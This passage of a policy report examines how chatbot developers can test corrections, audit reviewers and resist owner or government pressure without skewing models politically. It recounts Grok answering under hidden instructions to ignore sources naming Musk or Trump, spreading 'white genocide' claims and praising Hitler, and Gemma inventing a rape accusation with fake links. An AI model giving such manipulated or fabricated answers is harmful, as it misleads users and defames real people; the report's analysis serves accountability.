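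A developer has to apply corrections by the same rule whichever side they help. Suppose it stores 100 corrections that help the left in a search index and trains the model on 100 that help the right. If the stored corrections worked 61% of the time, as in FLARE's test, and the trained ones 93% of the time, as in the MIT experiment, 39 errors that hurt the left would remain, compared with 7 that hurt the right. Those rates come from very different experiments, but they show how a developer could accept the same number of corrections for each side and still fix more of the errors that hurt one of them.

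### Testing one correction

The developer should write a set of test questions and record the model's answers before applying the jobs correction, then ask the corrected model the same questions. The set below uses several question types from Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

| Type of question | Example | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What did the office forecast for jobs? (20 wordings) | The right figure |
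| Applied | Write a one-page briefing on the forecast | The right figure, without prompting |
| Estimate | Roughly how many more people might claim unemployment benefits? | An estimate that fits the figure |
| Challenge | Are you sure? I read that nobody would lose a job | The same figure, with its source |
| Related | What did the office forecast for poverty? | No new error |
| Mirrored | What is the best case for a higher minimum wage? And against? | Both cases equally well made |
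| Control | What does the office say about defence spending? | No change |

Controls are necessary because training can change more than it should. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, training a small model on a planted fact changed related beliefs, as expected, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. In a larger model, those beliefs were more stable, but the related ones didn't always update. A developer that tested only direct questions about the planted fact would have missed both problems.

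The mirrored questions need a score for slant as well as a check for errors. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), and gives the grader a left-wing and a right-wing answer for comparison. Some movement is legitimate, because an answer that used to claim there would be no job losses should sound less favourable to the minimum wage once it includes the right figure. But if answers about unions or taxes also moved to the right, the correction would have changed the model's slant as well as the fact. The test should therefore include mirrored questions on subjects where the jobs figure is irrelevant.

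To allow for chance variation, the developer should also run the old model twice and see how much its answers differ between runs. Only a larger difference between the old and corrected models counts as an effect of the correction. Coders who don't know which model wrote an answer can then record which side each new error favours. If the corrected model made 15 new errors on unrelated questions and 12 favoured the right, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time.

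With 1,000 corrections a year, though, a 5% threshold would produce about 50 false alarms, so the developer should retest any worrying result on fresh questions. It can save the full test for corrections that change the weights. It should run that test on both single corrections and whole batches, since side effects too small to detect one at a time could add up. A correction stored in a search index mainly needs the direct, applied and challenge questions, plus a check that it doesn't turn up where it isn't relevant. If a correction fails after training, the developer should restore the earlier weights and keep the right figure in the search index while it looks for a narrower fix.

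## Auditing the whole process for political skew

To find out whether the whole system of reports, rulings and fixes has made a model favor one political side, a developer has to test the finished model, compare it with a copy that never received the corrections, test whoever rules on the reports, and keep records that outsiders can check. Tests on single corrections, or on batches of them, can't show whether the whole system has had this effect.

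### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, from immigration to parenting. Each topic has five versions: one neutral, two mildly slanted (liberal and conservative) and two emotionally charged (liberal and conservative). The neutral question about the US border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the country is "being invaded", and the charged liberal version is a complaint about "racist border militarization".

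Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers on five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes.

| Axis | What the grader penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
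| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view and omitting others when the user didn't ask for one side |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts distorted the answers more than charged conservative prompts. The rubric is so strict that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

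OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If, for example, one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. The rate for political responses alone would be more informative, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

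### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposite sides, for example by asking for persuasive essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the model helped equally well with both. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly. The grader also records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges opposing views.

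Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the others ran with one, and Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

Anthropic has kept running the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic attributes the higher score to more even treatment of requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. That is a real improvement, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the model gets political facts right.

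Other developers' recent reports offer less evidence on political skew. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes tests of factuality and sycophancy but none of political bias. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which consisted of conversations users had flagged. It doesn't report which political side the errors favoured. OpenAI could find out with fairly little work by having coders sort the political errors its grader has already found.

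### What these tests miss

Both companies' bias tests mainly measure tone, coverage and willingness to help. A chatbot that wrote equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage could get full marks for even-handedness even if both essays wrongly said that the budget office forecast no job losses. OpenAI's score also combines bias in both directions into one number. If 60 answers leaned left and 60 leaned right before an update, and 70 leaned left and 10 leaned right afterwards, the score would probably improve because the total fell by a third, even though the remaining bias would be mostly to the left. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, although many corrections take effect there.

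Two outside tests come closer to counting errors by direction. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes a test in which the research group Just Facts put 100 multiple-choice questions to four chatbots and counted left-wing and right-wing falsehoods separately. This is the right thing to count, but the result depends heavily on who writes the questions. If the questions about left-wing myths are harder, the chatbots will seem to lean left.

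*Introducing NewsBench*, from the chatbot evaluator Forum AI, covers 12,542 expert-judged answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when answers were biased, Grok's mostly leaned right and the other three chatbots' leaned left. Errors and lean are reported separately, so a reader can't tell which side the errors helped.

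The grader may share the slant of the model it grades. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade a group of models that included GPT-5 thinking. Anthropic had other models regrade some of its pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models trained on much the same text could agree because both mistake one side's vocabulary for neutral language.

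The graders also interpreted the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down. To check its grader, a developer can take balanced answers, write a left-slanted and an equally right-slanted version of each, and see whether the grader penalises both by the same amount. People with different politics should first agree that the two versions are equally slanted.

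Results also depend on the task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. But in a Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning answer 80% of the time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on one political quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on another. So a developer should choose its test before seeing the results and keep it the same from year to year, because a change in the questions could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

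Most of these tests also use accounts with no history, so they would not detect the extra slant that the Algorithms+Elections Project found when ChatGPT could use its memory of the user.

### Training with and without the corrections

Testing the finished model can't show what caused a skew, because each new version also brings new training data and methods. The developer can test whether accepted political corrections caused it by training two copies from the same saved model. One copy gets all the planned training data, and the other gets the same data with ordinary examples in place of those corrections. The developer then asks both copies the same random sample of contested questions. Fact-checkers who don't know which copy wrote an answer mark the errors, and coders record which side each error favours.

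Suppose the sample has 5,000 questions. The copy without corrections makes 100 left-favouring and 100 right-favouring errors, and the copy with them makes 70 and 90. The corrections removed 40 errors but created a gap of 20 between left-favouring and right-favouring errors. Because both copies answered the same questions, the uncertainty depends only on the errors that one copy made and the other didn't. If those are just the 40 corrected errors, the 95% margin on the gap is about $1.96\sqrt{40}$, or 12, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

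Real copies would also differ by chance. If another 80 errors appeared or disappeared at random, the margin would rise to $1.96\sqrt{120}$, or about 21, and a gap of 20 would no longer be convincing. The developer can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and counting only errors that recur. It should also train more than one copy of each kind, because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

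Separating the questions the corrections addressed from the others helps show what caused a political shift in the model's answers. A shift confined to the corrected questions points to unequal reporting or unequal rulings. A shift on the other questions suggests that training on the corrections has changed the model's answers more broadly, which calls for a narrower fix.

A gap isn't a reason to discard the corrections, since in the example the copy without them has 40 more errors. The developer also needs to check how many errors of each kind remain, because the same corrections could make an initially lopsided model more balanced.

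Measuring the effect of thumbs ratings separately requires a third copy of the model, trained without any ratings from political conversations. Hillel and colleagues showed that preference data can also change what a model states as fact, so leaving out only the written corrections could miss part of users' influence.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's bias test compares results with and without user corrections, and there may be no published comparison that uses real corrections. The experiment by Törnberg and colleagues with simulated partisan audiences came close, but its feedback consisted of opinions rather than corrections.

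The New York Times ran a similar test on system prompts. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This shows the effect of the instructions, not of training. A developer could run the same kind of test on its search index with little effort by switching off the stored corrections and asking the questions again.

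### Testing the reviewers with matched reports

Acceptance rates can't show whether reviewers are fair, but a developer can test the reviewers directly by submitting matched reports of its own. Researchers test employers for discrimination in much the same way, by sending out job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name.

The budget forecast can be used to create a good matched pair of test reports. In one report, the chatbot's answer understates the forecast job losses, so the correction helps the right. In the other, the answer overstates them by the same amount, so the correction helps the left. Both reports cite the same page in the same words. The developer sends each to a different reviewer, mixed in with real reports. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones, and the developer has to keep the invented errors out of the training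 data.

Suppose the developer sends in 400 pairs in which every report is true.

| Verdicts on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both accepted | 300 |
| Only the one that helps the left accepted | 42 |
| Only the one that helps the right accepted | 18 |
| Both rejected | 40 |

Reviewers accepted 85.5% of the corrections that help the left and 79.5% of those that help the right. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 2 to 10. If reviewers had treated both kinds alike, a split as uneven as 42 to 18 would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. With only 100 pairs and the same rates, the range would be about −2 to 14, too wide to show whether reviewers treated the two kinds differently.

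The developer should also submit matched false reports. If reviewers also wrongly accept more of the false reports that help the left, they are applying a lower standard to that side. If they wrongly accept fewer, they may be better at judging that kind of claim, perhaps because they know the subject.

Test reports should enter before triage, because a report that triage discards never gets a verdict. The developer needs this test even if the finished model looks balanced. In the example, reviewers favour corrections that help the left. If users mostly reported errors that favour the left, the two biases would partly cancel out until either the users or the reviewers changed.

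Writing fair pairs is the hard part, because a reviewer may find one version more believable for good reasons, such as knowing that most forecasts predict some job losses. Changing a number in the chatbot's answer while keeping the source the same avoids much of this. It works less well for disputes over framing. For those, two people with opposing views should agree beforehand that the reports are equally strong. If a model does the judging, the developer can run thousands of pairs cheaply, and should rerun them whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

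### What the log should contain

These checks will be of little use later if nobody can reconstruct what happened to a report. The log entry for the jobs correction might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The office forecasts no job losses", with the question and full answer |
| Evidence | Page 3 of the forecast |
| Verdict | Wrong on a plain fact; correct it |
| Reason | The page gives a figure for lost jobs |
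| Direction | Helps the right (two coders agreed) |
| Change made | Note added to the search index on 3 March; example saved for the next training run |
| Version | Model, system prompt and index, before and after the change |

The log should include rejected reports and reports dropped at triage as well as successful ones. Otherwise an auditor can't check whether reviewers turned away more true corrections from one side. The developer should record changes as new entries and never overwrite old ones. An outside organisation could hold a dated copy, since only the Tow Center's separate copy revealed how Grokipedia's log had changed.

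The version field is easy to neglect. The developer should keep saved models at least until an auditor has finished with them, because nobody can rerun the comparison with and without corrections once a model's weights are deleted.

### Appeals and outside auditors

People can appeal only if they are told the result, and few of the ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey heard back from OpenAI. A short reply with the verdict, the reason and the evidence would be enough. Someone who hasn't seen the first verdict should judge the appeal. People who object to an accepted correction also need a way to appeal, or reviewers will hear only from those who wanted the change.

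Like error reports, appeals will come mostly from the people most invested in an issue. If reviewers overturn many rejections that hurt the right, the initial decisions may have been unfair to the right, or the right may appeal more of its strong cases. The developer should therefore have someone re-judge a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

It should publish the number of reports, acceptances and successful appeals by topic and direction, next to the results of its random audits, because the counts alone could mislead. Publishing some complete cases, with personal details removed, would let readers judge the reasoning.

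Brookings says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests lack transparency, and that it's unclear whether anyone outside the companies has audited them. This is a fairer criticism of OpenAI, which published only examples of its prompts, than of Anthropic, which released all its prompts and its instructions to the grader. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, are working with the company to review how its models handle free expression and political conversations.

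Auditing how the company handles corrections takes more than reviewing the model's answers. Auditors would have to draw their own sample from the full log, test copies of the model with and without the corrections, and publish their findings without needing the company's approval. The audit team should include people from both political sides, and someone other than the head of the corrections team should choose its members.

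### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes many of these duties on social media companies. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it has to give the user its reasons. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain through a free internal system. People who reported someone else's post as illegal can also complain if they disagree with the platform's decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision isn't binding. The very largest platforms also have to pay for an independent audit every year.

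Article 20 mostly doesn't apply to chatbots. It covers services that store information for their users and spread it to the public, and their decisions about whether content is illegal or breaks their terms. A chatbot's answer in a private conversation is the company's own output. A wrong jobs figure in that answer isn't illegal and usually doesn't breach the company's terms. Grok's public replies on X are harder to classify because X is an online platform, but a user who thinks such a reply is mistaken still has no right to a ruling on the facts.

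A chatbot that searches the web may count as an online search engine under the same law. If it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regulators can designate it as very large, and the company then has to assess risks to elections and public debate and pay for yearly audits. Article 20 would still not apply, because it covers platforms and not search engines. A developer could voluntarily adopt its duty to give reasons and its limit on automated decisions, which would both suit chatbot corrections well.

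### Signs of trouble

A developer should decide in advance which results will make it act, and should first confirm most statistical warnings on fresh material.

| Sign | Response once confirmed |
|---|---|
| The gap between left- and right-favouring errors widens in two audits running | Search harder for the neglected kind, and keep fixing the other |
| The copies trained with and without corrections differ on questions that no correction dealt with | Hold back the batch, then retrain on parts of it to find the cause |
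| Reviewers treat matched reports differently | Re-judge recent cases of that kind with a politically mixed pair of reviewers |
| Appeals from one side succeed much more often | Re-judge a random sample of unappealed decisions from both sides |
| The direction of reports changes suddenly but the audit results don't | Look for a campaign, or for a few very active users who have joined or left |
| Bias scores improve while the gap in errors grows | Act on the errors, and test the grader for slant |
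| Log entries disappear or change | Restore them from the outside copy, and publish no figures until they match |

Someone also needs the authority to delay a release when one of these signs appears. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. For political skew, that authority should belong to someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch date, and the company should log its reason whenever it overrules them.

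## Complaints from owners, officials and governments

Some complaints come from people who can overrule a company's reviewers or punish the company for refusing, such as its owner, politicians, people suing it, and governments that buy or regulate its products. These people can be as sincere and as selective as other users, but the company may do what they ask without first checking whether they are right.

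### Musk and Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-documented case, because Elon Musk objected to its answers in public. The first two incidents involved xAI's own staff. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that in February users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found that it had instructions to ignore sources naming Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. In May, Grok began raising unfounded claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review.

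In June a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. But The Decoder notes that several studies support Grok's statement. CSIS's count of deaths also supports it.

Musk then said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found replies falsely claiming that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths, and Axios found Holocaust denial. Neither report establishes whether xAI trained on any of the replies.

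Even if xAI had used only the true replies, they would have corrected mainly the errors that annoyed people who dislike "political correctness".

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. When the New York Times later tested Grok with the prompt in use on 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents" since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, it declined to answer the same question without neutral statistics. CSIS's yearly counts contradict the July answer, though that answer might be defensible if Grok had said it was also counting riots.

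On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI took Grok offline for a time and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, then restored the instruction a week later.

WUSF (2025) describes another change that followed a complaint by Musk. Grok had named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", one of his long-standing concerns. The question is mostly about values, so a reviewer would have replaced the first answer with a range of views, not the owner's.

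### Separating the prompt from the training

The Times asked Grok 41 questions from the research organisation NORC under successive system prompts. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, and answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (The Times, quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

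That is weak evidence of a general move to the right. Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would arise about 31% of the time. The division by subject is more informative, because it suggests that a short instruction to be "politically incorrect" doesn't push every answer in the direction its author wants. The questions came from a survey of ideology, so most of the shifts were changes of opinion rather than new factual errors.

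xAI also sold businesses a version called "Unprompted Grok", which ran without these instructions. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The prompt therefore probably caused most of the slant in the public version. But "neutral" may be generous, since the Times itself noted studies in which those two chatbots leaned left, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

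There is no comparable evidence about training. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so people using Grok on X that week got a new model as well as new instructions, and their screenshots can't be used to separate the two effects. The answer about Western civilisation changed overnight, almost certainly too fast for retraining to be the cause.

Outsiders can read a published prompt and test it, as the Times did, but they can't easily find out which "divisive facts" went into a training set. Axios reports that developers could also use preference tuning, or build a smaller model that draws on a larger one's knowledge but gives it an ideological slant. Researchers told Axios that such methods could be more pervasive than prompt changes and harder to detect.

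### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download and run themselves. Someone had asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape. According to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Gemma invented an accusation by a state trooper who doesn't exist, set it around a 1998 campaign, and supplied bogus links. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which was not its intended use.

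Senator Marsha Blackburn was right about the error and about how far Google could correct it. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), published by her office, quotes her second letter, in which she points out that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. Google could release a corrected version, but it couldn't change those copies. She also observed that Google's main model, Gemini, did not repeat the accusation, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent it. That is a reasonable criticism of the decision to offer Gemma on a public website without similar safeguards, but it doesn't show that those safeguards would survive in a model that anyone can download and modify.

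She also claimed that the error was part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, citing false allegations against herself and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Two cases can't establish a pattern, particularly when the people who found them were looking for errors about conservatives. Google could test the claim by asking Gemma the same question several times about each of a set of politicians from both parties and counting the invented accusations. With 50 politicians from each party, the test would reliably detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more, so it should include members of the House as well as senators.

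If Gemma invented accusations against both parties equally often, Blackburn's complaint would still be valid, but the fault would be unreliability rather than political bias. In either case, the evidence would not support her demand that Google shut down its models until it could control them.

### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging, according to KTVZ, that its chatbot had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that summer. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that, under the settlement, Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team to help reduce political bias and made-up information in its AI.

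Whether Starbuck was at the Capitol is a question of fact, and any user with the same evidence should have got the same correction. The advisory role goes well beyond that correction. An activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes may notice slanted answers that Meta's staff miss, but he will probably notice some kinds of slant more than others. Meta could get the benefit with less risk by also appointing someone from the other side, and by letting both advisers propose test questions and file reports but not rule on them. The joint statement says that Meta has made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias, but gives no figures to check this against.

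Starbuck has also sued Google over its AI's statements about him. In July 2026, Google failed to get the case dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines how Starbuck hopes to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An error report in a company's files could be important evidence of what the company knew. Lawsuits therefore give developers a good reason to act on reports of false statements about people, though the pressure will come mostly from people who can afford to sue.

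### What federal agencies must ask for

As a customer, the US government can put pressure on developers. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It applies to language models that agencies buy, except in national security systems. Under its first principle, models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under its second, models must be politically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

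When an agency seeks bids, it must request a way for users to give the vendor feedback on outputs that breach these principles, though a general email inbox is enough. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules and include a process for their own staff to report such outputs. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

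The memorandum doesn't specify how a vendor should judge a report, what evidence it needs, how soon it must reply or what records it must keep. Suppose an official complains that a chatbot is "ideological" for correctly reporting the budget office's poverty forecast. The truthfulness principle supports the answer, but a company that could lose a federal contract might remove the figure anyway.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the vendor receives the complaint and decides what to change, despite its conflict of interest, and recommends a public reporting system. The criticism is mostly fair, although the required process for agency staff could give agencies their own record of complaints. Hickok also notes that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", so the rules may not apply to models already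 in use. Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning OMB that Grok breached the neutrality rules, and says the government kept expanding its use of it. If agencies act on complaints about some vendors and ignore complaints about others, the neutrality rule could itself create skew.

### The FTC's draft on hidden steering

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a draft policy statement on 1 July 2026. In the announcement, the FTC (2026) said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. It argues that companies advertise their models as accurate, so customers reasonably expect accuracy. This theory could apply to every chatbot sold in the United States.

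Steptoe, a law firm, explains that the draft covers deliberate choices to put something else ahead of accuracy, not ordinary mistakes. A developer might make such a choice because of a state law, public pressure over politically sensitive answers, or its own preferences. A company could avoid a violation through clear and prominent disclosure. PPC Land (2026) adds that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and that the draft doesn't define where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

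Under this theory, changing an answer because a complaint came with good evidence would be an attempt at accuracy. Changing it because the owner disliked it could be deceptive, and so could rejecting true corrections to keep the number of corrections equal for each party. xAI's published prompts would probably not count as adequate disclosure, since few Grok users on X will read them.

The draft has not taken effect. The consultation closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the FTC's next step as processing the responses. As of early December, the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version, and even a final statement would only describe how it intends to apply existing law. The subpoenas it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn belong to a separate investigation of safety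 incidents, which Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October.

Responses to the draft disagree about whether a regulator should be involved. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI answers is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for medical, legal and financial decisions. The Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern about state laws but urges it to be restrained about its own powers. The digital rights group EFF (2026), writing with two other organisations, argues that the draft violates the right to free speech. It adds that developers make subjective choices at every stage, so there is no "unaltered" model for the FTC to send them back to.

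That last argument is convincing for emphasis and tone, where someone has to decide what a fair answer looks like. It is much weaker for plain facts. The budget office's forecast contains a jobs figure regardless of how a developer trained its model, and an instruction to hide that figure would be a distortion by any standard. But the cases most likely to attract a regulator's attention fall in between, such as the question of which side is more violent. There the FTC would have to make the same judgments as the developer while answering to a political administration.

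### What pressure adds and what it can override

Developers need some outside pressure. Their employees may share assumptions that make a slanted answer look normal, and in the large study of perceived slant, even many Democrats thought most companies' models leaned left. Developers' attempts at fairness can also go wrong. Axios cites AI-generated pictures of Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis, which appeared after Google and Meta seemingly tried to correct for a lack of diversity in their training images. People who object to results like these are reporting real errors, whatever their politics.

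The harm comes from acting on complaints without checking them. Suppose an owner complains about 40 left-favouring errors, and half of the complaints are mistaken. If reviewers accept 90% of the true complaints and 5% of the mistaken ones, they remove 18 left-favouring errors and create one right-favouring error, leaving the model with 17 fewer errors. If staff obey the owner, they remove 20 left-favouring errors and create 20 right-favouring ones. The total number of errors stays the same, and the balance between the two kinds shifts by 40 instead of 19.

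### One queue and one standard

The safest arrangement is to put every complaint in the same queue, whether it comes from the owner, a senator or a student, and to remove the sender's name before anyone rules on it. Under this arrangement, the cases above would have gone roughly as follows.

| Complaint | Kind of dispute | Ruling on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok said right-wing violence was deadlier | Plain fact, with some disagreement over definitions | Keep the claim, and name the counts and what they include |
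| Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to the West | Value | Give several views |
| Gemma invented a rape accusation | Plain fact | Block the claim at once, then look for similar inventions about others |
| Meta AI placed Starbuck at the Capitol | Plain fact | Correct it |

Some complaints in a single queue can still be handled ahead of others. Triage should put a false accusation of a crime first because of the harm it can do, whether the accused is a schoolteacher or a senator.

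Some outside demands, such as court orders and settlement terms, bind a company. The developer should record each one as an exception, noting who made the demand, their legal authority, the answers affected and a review date. An exception can justify withholding an answer, but not stating something the reviewers believe is false. If a government forbids an answer, the chatbot can say it isn't allowed to give one. Fact-checkers who don't know where the demands came from should later re-judge the changes, alongside a sample of ordinary cases.

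The developer should also publish each change to the system prompt before or as it takes effect, with the reason and the kind of complaint that led to it. For training, it can publish how many corrections it used on each topic, which side they helped and how many came from exceptions. If it asks the public for facts to train on, as Musk did, it should ask for reports of errors in every political direction and publish the reports it accepts.

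None of these measures can stop a determined owner. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish its prompts and review changes to them, but the July instructions still went live. Publishing the prompts did let outsiders connect the new answers to the new wording within days. A log of exceptions, with a copy kept outside the company like the log of ordinary corrections, would let outsiders trace changes made in training too, since those don't appear in prompts.
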